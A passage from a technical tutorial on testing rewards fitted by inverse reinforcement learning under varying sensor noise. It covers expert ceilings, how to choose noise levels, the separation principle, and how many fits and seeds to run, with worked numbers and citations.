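Errors in the records can look exactly like slips. If the sorter never slips but the person keeping the log writes down the wrong action 20% of the time, the return computed from the log is still −0.02 and the ratio is still −0.07. The highest ratio on this log is 0.8, at c = 1/9. Mistakes lower the return less when c is low, so someone who chose c by maximizing the ratio would wrongly conclude that the sorter doesn't mind bad items, when the real cause is clumsiness or poor record-keeping.

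One remedy is to account for the expert's limitations in the score. Lazzati and colleagues set a range, from L to U, for how far the expert's return might fall short of the best possible return. A reward fits perfectly if the expert's shortfall under that reward lies in the range. Otherwise, its score is the distance from the shortfall to the range. If L is positive, the zero reward no longer fits perfectly, because the expert's shortfall under it is 0.

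However, more rewards fit if we allow a wider range of shortfalls. If the sorter might fall short by anything from 0 to 0.05 per item, c can be anywhere from 0 to 10, rather than from 1/9 to 9. The wider range includes c = 0, which means that bad items do no harm.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) shows that observing less skilled experts as well can greatly shrink the set of rewards that fit. Suppose a novice takes every item, and we know that this earns at most 1.5 less per item than following the sensor. Then c can be at most about 3.4, because a larger c would make the novice lose more than 1.5 per item. We can set this limit only because we know roughly how much reward the novice's mistakes lose.

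### Which expert should the score use at a new noise level?

When the noise rises, "the expert" can mean the frozen expert, which keeps following the sensor, or the re-solved expert, which switches to the best policy for the new noise level. At ε = 0.3, the frozen expert earns −0.1 per item and the re-solved expert earns 0, so a policy that always leaves items will beat "the expert" if the term refers to the frozen one.

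Using the frozen expert instead of the re-solved one can reverse the ranking of two rewards. At ε = 0.3, the true reward has an optimality gap of 0.1 under the frozen expert and c = 1 has a gap of 0, so the wrong reward looks better. Under the re-solved expert, the true reward has a gap of 0 and c = 1 has a gap of 0.2.

Many papers report returns on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 1:

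scaled score = (J − J_random) / (J_expert − J_random).

A random sorter, who takes half the items regardless of the reading, earns −0.5 at every noise level. Here are the scaled scores of two policies, with each expert as the ceiling:

| ε | Following the sensor, frozen ceiling | Following the sensor, re-solved ceiling | Leaving everything, frozen ceiling | Leaving everything, re-solved ceiling |
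|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 |

An agent that optimises c = 1 follows the sensor at all four noise levels. With the frozen expert as the ceiling, its scaled score is always 1, so the score does not show the failure of transfer. The score for leaving everything rises with the noise, although that policy's return is always 0, because the frozen expert's return falls towards the random policy's and shrinks the denominator. At ε = 0.5 the expert's and random policy's returns are equal, so the score is undefined.

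A different problem with separation is that it can make the best policy look no better than chance. Separation is how often an outcome drawn from the sorter has a higher reward than one drawn from the random policy, with ties counted as half. At ε = 0.1 the true reward gets 65%, as does a reward with any other c above zero, because only the order of the outcomes matters. At ε = 0.3 the true reward gets 57.5% with the frozen expert and 50% with the re-solved one. The re-solved expert is the best policy for that noise level, but it leaves every item, so it gives up the gains from good items as well as avoiding the losses from bad ones.

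The frozen expert is still useful as the copied-policy baseline, but it shouldn't define a perfect score. In a simulation, the tester can compute the re-solved expert from the true reward. If the expert is a person, the closest substitute is a recording of that person at the new noise level after they have had time to adapt, though they may not adapt fully.

### Ceilings that are not really ceilings

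Even without a shift, the expert's return may not be the highest possible. In large simulated tasks, researchers usually train the expert with reinforcement learning, which may not find the best policy. Metz and colleagues used four trained experts per environment and had no policy known to be optimal for any environment.

*On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) reports scores above the ceiling. They searched for a better formula for turning an imitation system's estimates into rewards, using as fitness the distance between the trained agent's behaviour and the expert's, where lower was better. They then scaled the agents' returns so that a random policy scored 0 and an expert policy scored 1. On Asterix, a simplified Atari game, one version of their method scored 1.33 and the same version of an older method, GAIL, scored 1.44.

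When scores are averaged, a score above 1 on one game can hide shortfalls on others. In another version of the test, GAIL scored 1.18, 0.76 and 0.61 on three games, for an average of 0.85, and the new method averaged 0.80. If we count GAIL's 1.18 as 1, its average falls to 0.79, slightly below the new method's. Neither difference is large, but GAIL's lead came entirely from beating the expert on one game, even though the expert's score was supposed to be the maximum.

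Trained experts also differ between seeds. Sapora and colleagues used five seeds to train agents on the true reward of a simulated walking robot, and the agents' returns averaged 2,675 with a standard deviation of 292. If another agent earns 2,200 and a random policy earns 0, that agent's scaled score is 0.92 when the expert is one standard deviation below average and 0.74 when the expert is one above.

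Errors in the records set a different kind of ceiling. If someone records a choice between two actions wrongly 20% of the time, a reward that predicts every real choice correctly will agree with only 80% of the record. More generally, if a model predicts a share q of the real choices and a share f of the records are wrong, the expected agreement is

q(1 − f) + (1 − q)f.

With f = 0.2, a recorded agreement of 74% means that the model predicted 90% of the real choices. A model that agrees with much more than 80% of a long record has probably fitted the recording errors, or the error rate is lower than the tester thought. The tester can estimate that rate by having two people record the same choices independently. If each is wrong 20% of the time, they will disagree on 32% of the choices.

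This correction assumes that errors are equally likely for every choice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* made that assumption when fitting its reward, allowing a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of those random answers would be right by luck, so we would expect a perfect reward to agree with 95% of the answers. Metz and colleagues instead add noise to the rewards behind each simulated comparison, so most of the flipped labels are for pairs with nearly equal rewards. A perfect reward would then agree with the labels less often on close pairs than on easy ones, and a single correction would be wrong for both.

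### Reporting the score

A report of a score on the expert's policy should include the score's formula and best possible value, because the name "fitness" doesn't identify either. It should also say what policy the expert was following and at what noise level, and give the returns of the random, frozen and re-solved policies alongside any scaled score. The re-solved expert should be the ceiling, and scores above 1 should be reported unchanged because they show that the assumed ceiling was too low. If the score measures agreement with recorded actions, the report should estimate the recording error. If the expert was trained, it should include results from more than one seed.

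For the sorting example, such a report might read: "At ε = 0.3, the fit with c = 1 earned −0.1 per item. Random choice earned −0.5, the frozen expert −0.1 and the re-solved expert 0. The scaled score is 0.8, with the re-solved expert as the ceiling."

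## Which noise levels should be tested?

A noise level is worth testing if rival fitted rewards lead to different behaviour at that level. In the sorting example, the expert with c = 3 stops taking any items once the noise ε passes 0.25. Raising ε from 0.2 to 0.3 therefore changes the expert's choices, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 does not.

### How much a level can narrow the fit

At ε = 0.1 the expert follows the sensor, so c could be anything from 1/9 to 9. Suppose we watch the same expert at two more noise levels. At ε = 0.2 it still follows the sensor, so c is between 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 0.8/0.2 = 4. At ε = 0.3 it leaves everything, so c is above 0.7/0.3 = 7/3. Together, these observations put c between 7/3 and 4, which reduces the width of the interval from about 8.9 to about 1.7.

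We would learn far less from levels of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. The expert follows the sensor at all three, and the tightest limits, from ε = 0.15, put c between about 0.18 and 5.67. The level of 0.05 adds nothing, because every c that fits the expert's choices at 0.1 also fits those at 0.05.

More generally, since a sorter with c of 1 or more switches at ε = 1/(1 + c), two such fits c₁ < c₂ lead to different choices only when

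1/(1 + c₂) < ε < 1/(1 + c₁).

Tests can separate c = 2 from c = 8 only at noise levels between 0.11 and 0.33, so no amount of data at 0.05 or 0.4 would help. A larger problem may have no formula for these limits, but a tester can still compute the best policy for each rival fit at closely spaced noise levels, find where the policies change, and test on both sides of each change. Choosing levels this way needs no new data from the expert.

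A tester who chooses noise levels one at a time can keep halving the range of possible values for c. The midpoint between 7/3 and 4 is about 3.17, and a sorter with that c switches from following the sensor to leaving everything at ε = 0.24. The expert still follows the sensor at that level, so c is below 3.17. In a further test at about ε = 0.267, the expert leaves everything, which raises the lower limit to 2.75.

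These observations improve the fit, so they can't also count as a test of it. A noise level of 0.4 could still serve as a test, because every value of c left in the range predicts that the expert will leave every item at that level. An expert who took items at 0.4 would contradict the whole model, not just one value of c.

Real experts don't switch so sharply. At ε = 0.24, taking an item after a "good" reading is worth only 0.04 to the expert, and a sorter who hesitates according to the Bradley–Terry formula would take it 51% of the time. Because this sorter hesitates, we can learn something about c from choices at any noise level. To estimate c with a standard error of 0.1, we would need about 3,700 choices at ε = 0.1, 2,400 at ε = 0.3 and 2,000 at ε = 0.5, where the sensor is useless. More noise helps here because bad items turn up more often after "good" readings, so c has more influence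 on those choices. These figures assume that we know exactly how the sorter hesitates.

### When more noise reveals nothing about the reward

In some problems, no choice of noise levels would help. Take the driver from earlier, who is a distance x off the centre of the lane, makes a correction a, and pays a cost of (x − a)² + r·a². This time the driver has a poor view of the lane. Let x̂ be the driver's best estimate of x, and v the variance of the error in that estimate. The expected cost is

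v + (x̂ − a)² + r·a².

The driver's correction can't change v, so the best correction is x̂/(1 + r). With r = 1, the driver corrects half of the estimated deviation whether the day is clear or foggy. Fog makes the estimate worse and raises the cost, but it doesn't change the *gain* (the share of the estimated deviation that the driver corrects).

Control engineers call the general version of this result the *separation principle*. It holds when the dynamics are linear, the costs are quadratic, and the noise is additive and Gaussian, which is called *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) proves it by splitting the expected cost into a part that no controller can affect and a squared term that measures how far the controller departs from the rule that would be best if it could see the state. A controller that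 can't see the state can't always make this term zero, but it does best by applying the same rule to its estimate of the state. The equation for the rule's gain includes the dynamics and the costs but not the sensor noise. The noise enters through the equation for the estimate, which doesn't include the costs.

Two rewards that share a gain therefore lead to the same behaviour at every level of sensor noise. Suppose two drivers make a correction a to a deviation x. The first dislikes effort and has a cost of (x − a)² + a². The second doesn't mind effort but likes a smooth ride and wants to remove only half the deviation at a time, with a cost of (x/2 − a)². Both correct half of the estimated deviation at any level of fog. On ice, where a correction has only half its usual effect, the first driver makes a correction of 0.4x and the second makes one of x. If a fitted reward matched the wrong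 driver, it would have zero regret at every noise level but fail on ice.

*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2018) describes earlier methods that start from the gain and search for cost functions that would produce it. Data from ten noise levels would give such a method ten estimates of the same gain. Combining them may make the estimate more precise, but it can't distinguish between cost functions that produce the same gain.

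The separation principle fails if the noise depends on the size of the signal, as it does in human movement. The best gain and the best way of estimating the state then depend on each other, so Schultheis and colleagues have to alternate between computing one and computing the other. The principle also fails when actions affect what the sensor picks up. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) studies sensors whose readings depend on the product of the state and the action. It shows that the standard LQG controller can even be a local maximum of the cost in this setting, so that small changes to it in any direction would lower the cost.

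Costs that aren't quadratic can break the principle too. Suppose a driver loses 3 points for each metre the car ends up left of centre and 1 point for each metre right of it, and effort is free. With perfect sight, the driver aims for the centre whatever the two penalties are. With a normally distributed error, the best aim is 0.67 standard deviations right of centre, which is 0.2 metres if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres and 0.4 metres if it is 0.6. The car then has a 25% chance of ending up on the left. An observer could therefore infer the ratio of the penalties from the driver's behaviour with noise, but not with perfect sight.

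A tester can check for this problem in advance by computing the best policy for each rival reward at each proposed noise level. If the policies match at every level, the tester should change the dynamics instead of the noise.

### Four designs

Many tests with graded noise resemble ImageNet-C, an image-recognition benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). It applies 15 types of corruption, such as blur and random noise, to the same images at five levels of severity, making 75 combinations. Models tested on the benchmark may not be trained on the corrupted images. The other three designs come from research on agents that learn from rewards or demonstrations.

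- Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, wanted to know how much an expert's performance suffers when noise disturbs its actions. They tested agents trained with three algorithms on three simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and walking on two legs.
- Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *IL-flOw*, wanted to check that a learned reward gives lower scores to worse behaviour. They made 1,000 recordings of increasingly clumsy experts for each of three simulated robots, drawing a new noise level at random for each recording.
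- Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, taught agents tasks with several stages, such as collecting coffee and then taking it to an office. The agents learned a *reward machine*, a kind of flow chart that tracks the completed stages and gives out the reward, from sensors that sometimes misreported events.

| Design | Noise affects | Levels | Result at the highest level |
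|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | Observations | Five severities of each corruption | Often hides the object |
| Maran and colleagues | Actions | Ten, equally spaced from 0 to 0.3 | No significant drop in at least seven of nine cases |
| Chang and colleagues | Actions | Drawn at random from 0 to 1.5 | The expert does no better than a random policy |
| Parac and colleagues | Observations | Sensor confidence of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8 | Performance drops on one of six tasks |

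The two studies of action noise don't show how well a learned reward works when sensors get worse. An agent whose actions are noisy still sees the state correctly, so it has no reason to distrust its observations.

Parac and colleagues varied the observation noise, testing their method, Prob-IRM, at confidence levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. It solved five of the six tasks at all three levels, though it took longer to learn the coffee task at higher noise. On the remaining task, which required visiting four places in order, it succeeded at 1.0 and 0.9 but did worse at 0.8 because of one particularly difficult seed. With only three levels tested, the results can't show where between 0.9 and 0.8 performance starts to drop.

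Task length affected the results as much as the noise level did. At a confidence of 0.8, Prob-IRM did well on sequences of up to three places, slightly worse with four and much worse with five. If each required event has an 80% chance of being labelled correctly, the chance of getting every label right falls from 51% for three events to 33% for five, so the same noise level can be mild for a short task and severe for a long one.

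The agents in this study learned their reward machines and acted on them at the same noise level. A drop in performance at 0.8 could therefore come from a worse reward machine, worse sensing while acting, or both. Comparing these agents with a second group that had correct, handwritten reward machines helps separate the two causes. A direct test of transfer would be to learn the reward machine at one noise level, freeze it, and use it at the others.

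### Where the range should start and end

The range should include a run with no noise and one at the source's own noise level. At ε = 0, a sorter with any c above zero follows the sensor and has no regret, so any loss there must come from a fault in the training or the code. In Parac and colleagues' experiments, an older method that treats the sensor readings as correct failed on one task in all conditions, including the one without noise. They attribute the failure to their training set-up, which gave the method so many examples at once that it ran out of time. Without the noise-free run, it would have been easy to blame the failure on noise.

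The highest noise level tested should be just past the point where the re-solved expert does no better than the best policy that ignores the sensor. For the sorter, that policy is to leave everything, and an expert with c = 3 adopts it at ε = 0.25, so a test at 0.3 shows the switch. A test at 0.4 reveals no bad fit that 0.3 misses, because every c below 7/3 leads to mistakes at 0.3, but only those below 1.5 do at 0.4. It can still show how much larger the losses become.

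Chang and colleagues stopped at 1.5 because that much noise reduced the expert to the level of a random policy. That limit is sensible for their purpose, but it is based on a frozen expert. The frozen sorter doesn't fall to the random policy's return of −0.5 until ε = 0.5, whereas the re-solved expert stops using the sensor at a much lower noise level. By contrast, Maran and colleagues' highest noise level barely changed performance in most of their cases, so the results don't show how much noise those agents could tolerate.

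The highest noise level should also leave the task possible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a model's representations of images, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity 5, the highest, because the corruption often obscures the object.

### Units and spacing

Expressing noise as a fraction of each signal's own standard deviation puts different signals on a common scale. Suppose that over a typical run, a robot's position has a standard deviation of 2 metres and a joint's angle has a standard deviation of 0.05 radians. A random error of 0.1 in each signal's units would be 5% of the standard deviation for position but twice the standard deviation for angle. The standard deviations should come from the source data and stay fixed, because if they were recalculated from the noisy data, they would grow with the noise.

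Noise added to actions should also be compared with the size of the action space. Maran and colleagues describe their strongest noise, 0.3, as close to the radius of the action space (the distance from its centre to its edge). But by the ranges they list, it is only 15% of that radius for the pendulum and 30% for the other two tasks.

Even a noise level given as a probability can mislead, because the same value can correspond to very different error rates. Parac and colleagues define "sensor confidence" as the chance that an event really happened, given that the sensor reported it. In the sorting example, where half the items are good, a confidence of 0.8 after a "good" reading corresponds to ε = 0.2. But in their worked example, coffee machines occupy only 2 of 108 squares, so most squares are chances for a false alarm, and a sensor that is right 99% of the time has a confidence of only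 0.65. To reach 0.8, it could be wrong only about 0.5% of the time, roughly one-fortieth the error rate of the sorter's sensor.

The effect of an ImageNet-C severity level also depends on the type of noise. In SwordBench's tests of CLIP, a model that links images and text, one type of random noise visibly reduced accuracy from severity 3 and another only from severity 4. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, reports that results on images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

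Equal steps are a reasonable default if the important changes could happen anywhere in the range. If they might happen at very low noise, it is better to multiply the level by about three each time, as in 0.01, 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, and add zero separately. The simulated two-legged robot described earlier had lost 84% of its return at a noise of 0.10, so a grid that started there would miss most of the fall. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to the effect of noise on networks' errors. Such curves are nearly flat at both ends, so most of the levels should be in the steep middle part.

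Evenly spaced noise levels don't test evenly spaced thresholds. For the sorter, levels of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 test whether c is below 9, 4, 2.33 and 1.5, respectively. If we know only that c is between 1 and 9, we might prefer to divide that range by equal ratios, at about 5.2, 3 and 1.7, which correspond to noise levels of 0.16, 0.25 and 0.37.

### How the noise behaves over time

The best behaviour can differ between two tests with the same noise level if errors persist in one and not in the other. Suppose the sorter gets two readings of each item at ε = 0.3. If the errors are independent, two "good" readings raise the belief that the item is good to 0.84, and an expert with c = 3 takes it. Following this rule earns 0.11 per item on average. If the second reading always repeats the first, two "good" readings raise the belief only to 0.7, and the expert should leave the item. An agent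 that wrongly treats the repeated readings as independent takes the item and loses 0.1 per item on average.

Parac and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their method. When an agent stays on one square, it repeatedly receives the same uncertain label, and the method counts each repeat as new evidence. Three labels that each give a 65% chance of a coffee machine would raise the agent's belief that it has found one to about 96%.

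Independent errors are often easier to handle than constant ones. Maran and colleagues suggest that their agents coped well because the noise averaged zero and was independent at each step, so its effects didn't accumulate. Over 100 steps, uncorrected independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 have a total with a standard deviation of 1, whereas a constant error of 0.1 adds up to 10. A test that uses only independent noise could make a reward look safe for a robot whose camera is slightly misaligned all day.

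When a disturbance begins can also matter. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, compares changes made before a task starts with similar changes made partway through. One policy, LingBot-VA, succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera changed before the start and 60.8% when it changed during the task. The pattern reversed when the object's target location moved. The policy then succeeded 56.7% of the time if the move came before the start and 29.2% if it came during the task. A report should therefore state how large errors are, how long they last, and when they begin.

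### What the agent knows about the noise

The tester also has to decide whether to tell the agent how noisy its sensor is. If the agent is told, the test measures how well the reward works with appropriate planning. If it isn't, the test also measures whether the agent can detect that its sensor has got worse. The sorter can't detect this from one reading per item, but it could from two independent readings per item, which disagree 18% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 42% at ε = 0.3.

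The older method in Parac and colleagues' study did not account for noise. It performed well on five tasks with perfect sensors but worse on all five with noisy ones. Prob-IRM, which received the probability of each event, performed much better with noisy sensors. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the value of knowing the noise level. A cleaner comparison would run the same agent twice with the same frozen reward, giving it the noise level in only one of the runs.

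Chang and colleagues add noise to the recorded states when they fit their reward, and they give the reward model the noise level as an input. This smooths the reward, so an agent far from the expert's behaviour still gets some guidance. Adding noise during fitting doesn't test the reward under noisy sensors.

### Why an average over levels can mislead

Testers often average the results over all noise levels, but the average depends on which levels they chose. Here is the average regret of two fits from the sorting example, when the expert has c = 3 and each agent knows the noise level:

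| Levels tested | Fitted c = 1 | Fitted c = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.025 |
| 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

The fit with c = 8 looks four times better on one grid and three times worse on the other. Someone who had seen the results could choose either grid and defend it, so testers should fix the levels before they see how the rewards perform. A pilot run can help find the right range, as long as its results stay out of the final comparison. SwordBench chose its severity level and two noise types partly because accuracy dropped consistently under those conditions. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs damaged images, but it would bias an estimate of how much damage noise usually does.

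The area under the whole regret curve doesn't depend on how the tested noise levels are spaced, but it still depends on the endpoints. Between ε = 0.1 and 0.3, the area is about 0.003 for c = 1 and 0.019 for c = 8. Extending the range to 0.4 raises the area for c = 1 to about 0.023 and leaves the area for c = 8 unchanged, which reverses the ranking. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) discusses a similar problem with a score called ROBY, which is the share of a range of disturbances over which a model performs acceptably. The score is informative only if every comparison uses the same maximum disturbance.

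An average over noise levels has a clear meaning when its weights reflect how often each level will occur in use. If the sorter's sensor has an error rate of 0.1 on 95% of days and 0.3 on the rest, the expected regret is 0.005 per item for c = 1 and zero for c = 8. Without such weights, reporting the result at every level is better.

Researchers studying deliberate attacks on image classifiers came to a similar conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed plotting robustness against the size of the disturbance instead of measuring it at one size. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) showed that the choice of size can heavily bias comparisons made at a single size. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still treats the curve as the main tool that should guide such evaluations.

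Their curves show the share of images that a classifier gets right under every disturbance up to a given size. That share can only fall as the size increases, so it makes sense to ask for the largest disturbance a classifier can withstand. But regret under random noise can rise and then fall, so a fit may have no single maximum tolerable noise level. If we accept a regret of up to 0.05 per item, the fit with c = 1 is acceptable for noise levels up to 0.275. The fit with c = 8 is acceptable up to 0.11, unacceptable from there to 0.225, and acceptable again above that.

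## What has to be repeated with new random seeds, and how often?

A fitted reward can pass or fail a test by chance. For example, we can fit c to 100 choices made at ε = 0.1 by a sorter who has c = 3 and chooses with the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula. In about 9% of such samples, the sorter takes so many items after "bad" readings that the fitted c falls below 7/3. At ε = 0.3, an agent with such a c follows the sensor and loses 0.1 per item. With any other fit, the agent leaves every item and loses nothing.

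The average regret over many fits is therefore about 0.009 per item, but a tester who fits the reward once will find a regret of either 0 or 0.1. Testing the same agent on a million more items won't change which of the two it is, so the tester has to refit the reward to new choices.

To repeat a computer experiment with different random choices, researchers change the *seed*, the number from which the program generates those choices. A seed can control several stages of the experiment, so it matters which stages are rerun with a new one.

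### Where chance enters

| Stage | What chance decides | How to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Which situations and choices end up in the data | Sample new behaviour and refit the reward |
| Reward fit | The model's starting values and the order of the data | Refit the reward to the same data |
| Policy training | The policy's starting values and what it tries | Train a new policy on the same reward |
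| Noise | Which errors the sensor makes | Draw new errors |
| Test episodes | Starting states and other events during the test | Run more episodes |

Each stage depends on the ones before it. Running more test episodes gives a more precise score for one policy, but that policy came from one training run on one fitted reward. The extra episodes don't show what other demonstrations or another training run would have produced. If the expert is itself a trained agent, its training adds another source of randomness.

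Errors that persist across episodes need particular care, because running more episodes does not sample them again. If a program draws one camera misalignment and keeps it for 1,000 episodes, the tester has sampled that noise only once.

*GzDRL* (2026), which presents a simulator for training robots, isolates the effect of policy training by testing every policy on the same 20 episodes. On a hovering task, five training runs with the same seed gave learning curves that coincided, while five runs with different seeds gave widely scattered curves. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that calculations on graphics processors can vary even when the seed is fixed, so seeds don't always give such exact control.

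Seeds can also appear to differ only because each was tested on too few episodes. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) checks for this with a low-cost robot arm. Four training seeds of a model called SmolVLA, each trained on 200 demonstrations, succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7 of 10 episodes. The arm failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of those episodes, respectively. Differences this large would be rare if the four policies were equally good at starting (p = 0.001). Once the arm had started, the four had similar success rates. With another model, ACT, the seeds differed no more than repeated tests of a single policy might.

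Policy training can also affect the fitted reward, because many IRL methods train policies while searching for the reward. In *Inferring Cost Functions Using Reward Parameter Search and Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Arditi, Kunavar and colleagues studied how much people mind effort when they stand up from a squat. They trained 20 simulated agents with each of seven effort penalties. On average, the agents' movements changed in the expected direction as the penalty rose, but the highest-scoring agents did not follow that trend. Someone who kept only the highest-scoring agent for each penalty could have matched a person to the wrong penalty.

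### New fits before new policy runs

Suppose a tester makes F fits and trains R policies on each. Let σ_fit be the standard deviation between fits and σ_run the standard deviation between policies trained on the same fit. The variance of the overall average is

σ_fit²/F + σ_run²/(F·R).

The square root of this variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. If σ_fit is 0.2 and σ_run is 0.1, ten fits with five runs each give

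√(0.04/10 + 0.01/50) ≈ 0.065.

Here is how that compares with other designs.

| Fits | Runs per fit | Policies trained | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.064 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.046 |

Treating the 50 results from ten fits as independent gives a standard error of about 0.032, half the correct value. That figure would be right only if each result came from a separate fit. With ten fits, doubling the runs per fit barely reduces the correct standard error, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.063.

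The best balance also depends on cost. For a fixed budget, the ideal number of runs per fit is

R = (σ_run/σ_fit) · √(cost of a fit / cost of a run).

In this example, five runs per fit would be ideal only if a fit, including its new demonstrations, took 100 times the resources of a policy run. If both took the same resources, one run per fit would be best, but measuring the two kinds of spread separately requires at least two runs on some fits. McKinney and colleagues used a ten-by-five design in an experiment described in the next section.

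If no new demonstrations are available, the tester can draw whole demonstrations at random from the existing set, allowing repeats, and refit the reward to each new sample. If the data come from several people, it is safer to draw people at random and include all the demonstrations from each person drawn, because one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

Results can vary much more between rewards than between training runs on the same reward. In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025), a language model wrote reward functions for simulated robots from a description of the task. These rewards were not fitted to an expert, but the experiment had the same nested structure, with ten separate attempts to write a reward and several policies trained on each one. On the task of making a four-legged robot run fast, the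 average speeds from the ten rewards had a standard deviation of 2.50. For the best of those rewards, the standard deviation between four training seeds was 0.42.

### Giving competing rewards the same luck

Two rewards can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same noise draws. Suppose that at ε = 0.3 one agent takes every item and another takes only those the sensor reads as "good". If both face the same items and readings, they get identical results after every "good" reading, so luck with those items doesn't affect the difference between them. On 1,000 items, the standard error of that difference is 0.050, compared with 0.075 if each agent gets its own items.

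In general, with n pairs of results, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)/n,

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation within pairs. If the standard deviations are equal and ρ is 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. It has no effect if the results are unrelated, as when one agent leaves everything and always gets 0. If ρ is negative, pairing makes the comparison less precise.

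Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing seeds in a simulated economy with 100 households. The study compared learned government policies with and without a basic income, using the same 22 seeds. Correlations between the paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one version, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039, with a 95% interval from 0.027 to 0.052. Ignoring the pairing would have widened the interval from the same 44 runs, which would then have ranged from a fall of 0.097 to a rise of 0.018.

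Running two methods with the same seed doesn't automatically make their results paired, because the methods may still draw different random numbers. If one method uses more random numbers to set up its network, every later draw will differ between the two. Giving each stage its own random number generator avoids this. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) treats the results of different algorithms as unpaired.

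A comparison of two reward-learning methods should use the same samples of demonstrations and the same noise draws for both. It should also cover many samples, because even a very precise result on one sample could change on the next.

### Intervals that respect the fits

The *bootstrap* is a common way to form an interval without assuming that results follow a bell curve. With ten fits of five runs each, an analyst first averages the five runs for each fit, then draws ten of these averages at random, allowing repeats, and takes their mean. The analyst repeats the draw 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the resulting means forms the interval. Drawing from the 50 individual runs instead would wrongly treat them as independent.

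If each fit was tested at several noise levels, the tester should draw its results at all those levels together, since an unusually low c affects all of them. For a paired comparison, the tester draws whole pairs. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) follows this general approach. It compares variants of a method on the same 50 training seeds, takes the difference for each seed, and resamples seeds to form intervals.

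The bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few fits, because a small sample rarely contains the full range of outcomes. You can instead multiply the standard error by a number from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the small sample but assumes the results have a roughly bell-shaped spread. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives multipliers of 4.303 for three results and 2.262 for ten. In the ten-by-five example, the 95% interval is then the average plus or minus 0.15. With only three fits, it would be plus or minus 0.51.

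### How many repeats are enough?

Reinforcement learning papers once typically used five random seeds, and many used fewer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' results differed enough to seem to come from different algorithms (p = 0.0016), so five seeds can be too few to compare algorithms reliably.

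Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, staged a similar comparison with five seeds per group and found a "significant" difference (p = 0.031) between two copies of the same algorithm. They recommend choosing the number of seeds by a *power calculation*, which starts from the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

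n = 15.7 · σ²/Δ²

independent results, where σ is the standard deviation between them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models with reinforcement learning, works this out for a standard deviation of 0.05. A gain of 5 percentage points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points needs 44, and a gain of 2 points needs 99. With paired seeds and a correlation of 0.9, about 12 pairs would be enough to detect the 2-point gain.

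For learned rewards, n should be the number of reward model fits. If σ_fit is 0.2 and σ_run is 0.1, as before, and each fit gets one policy run, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two unpaired methods takes 79 fits per method.

The calculation needs an estimate of σ, usually from a small pilot experiment. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds for a paired comparison. Colas and colleagues prefer at least 20, because small pilots tend to underestimate the spread. In one of their examples, an unlucky five-seed pilot would lead a researcher to use 7 seeds per method when 17 were needed. They also advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 results and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two methods to have different spreads.

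*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, shows that the benefit of extra seeds can diminish quickly. The interval's average relative width across tasks fell from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. But on two tasks the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Even with ten seeds, the width ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to 30% on the hardest, so no single number of seeds suits every task.

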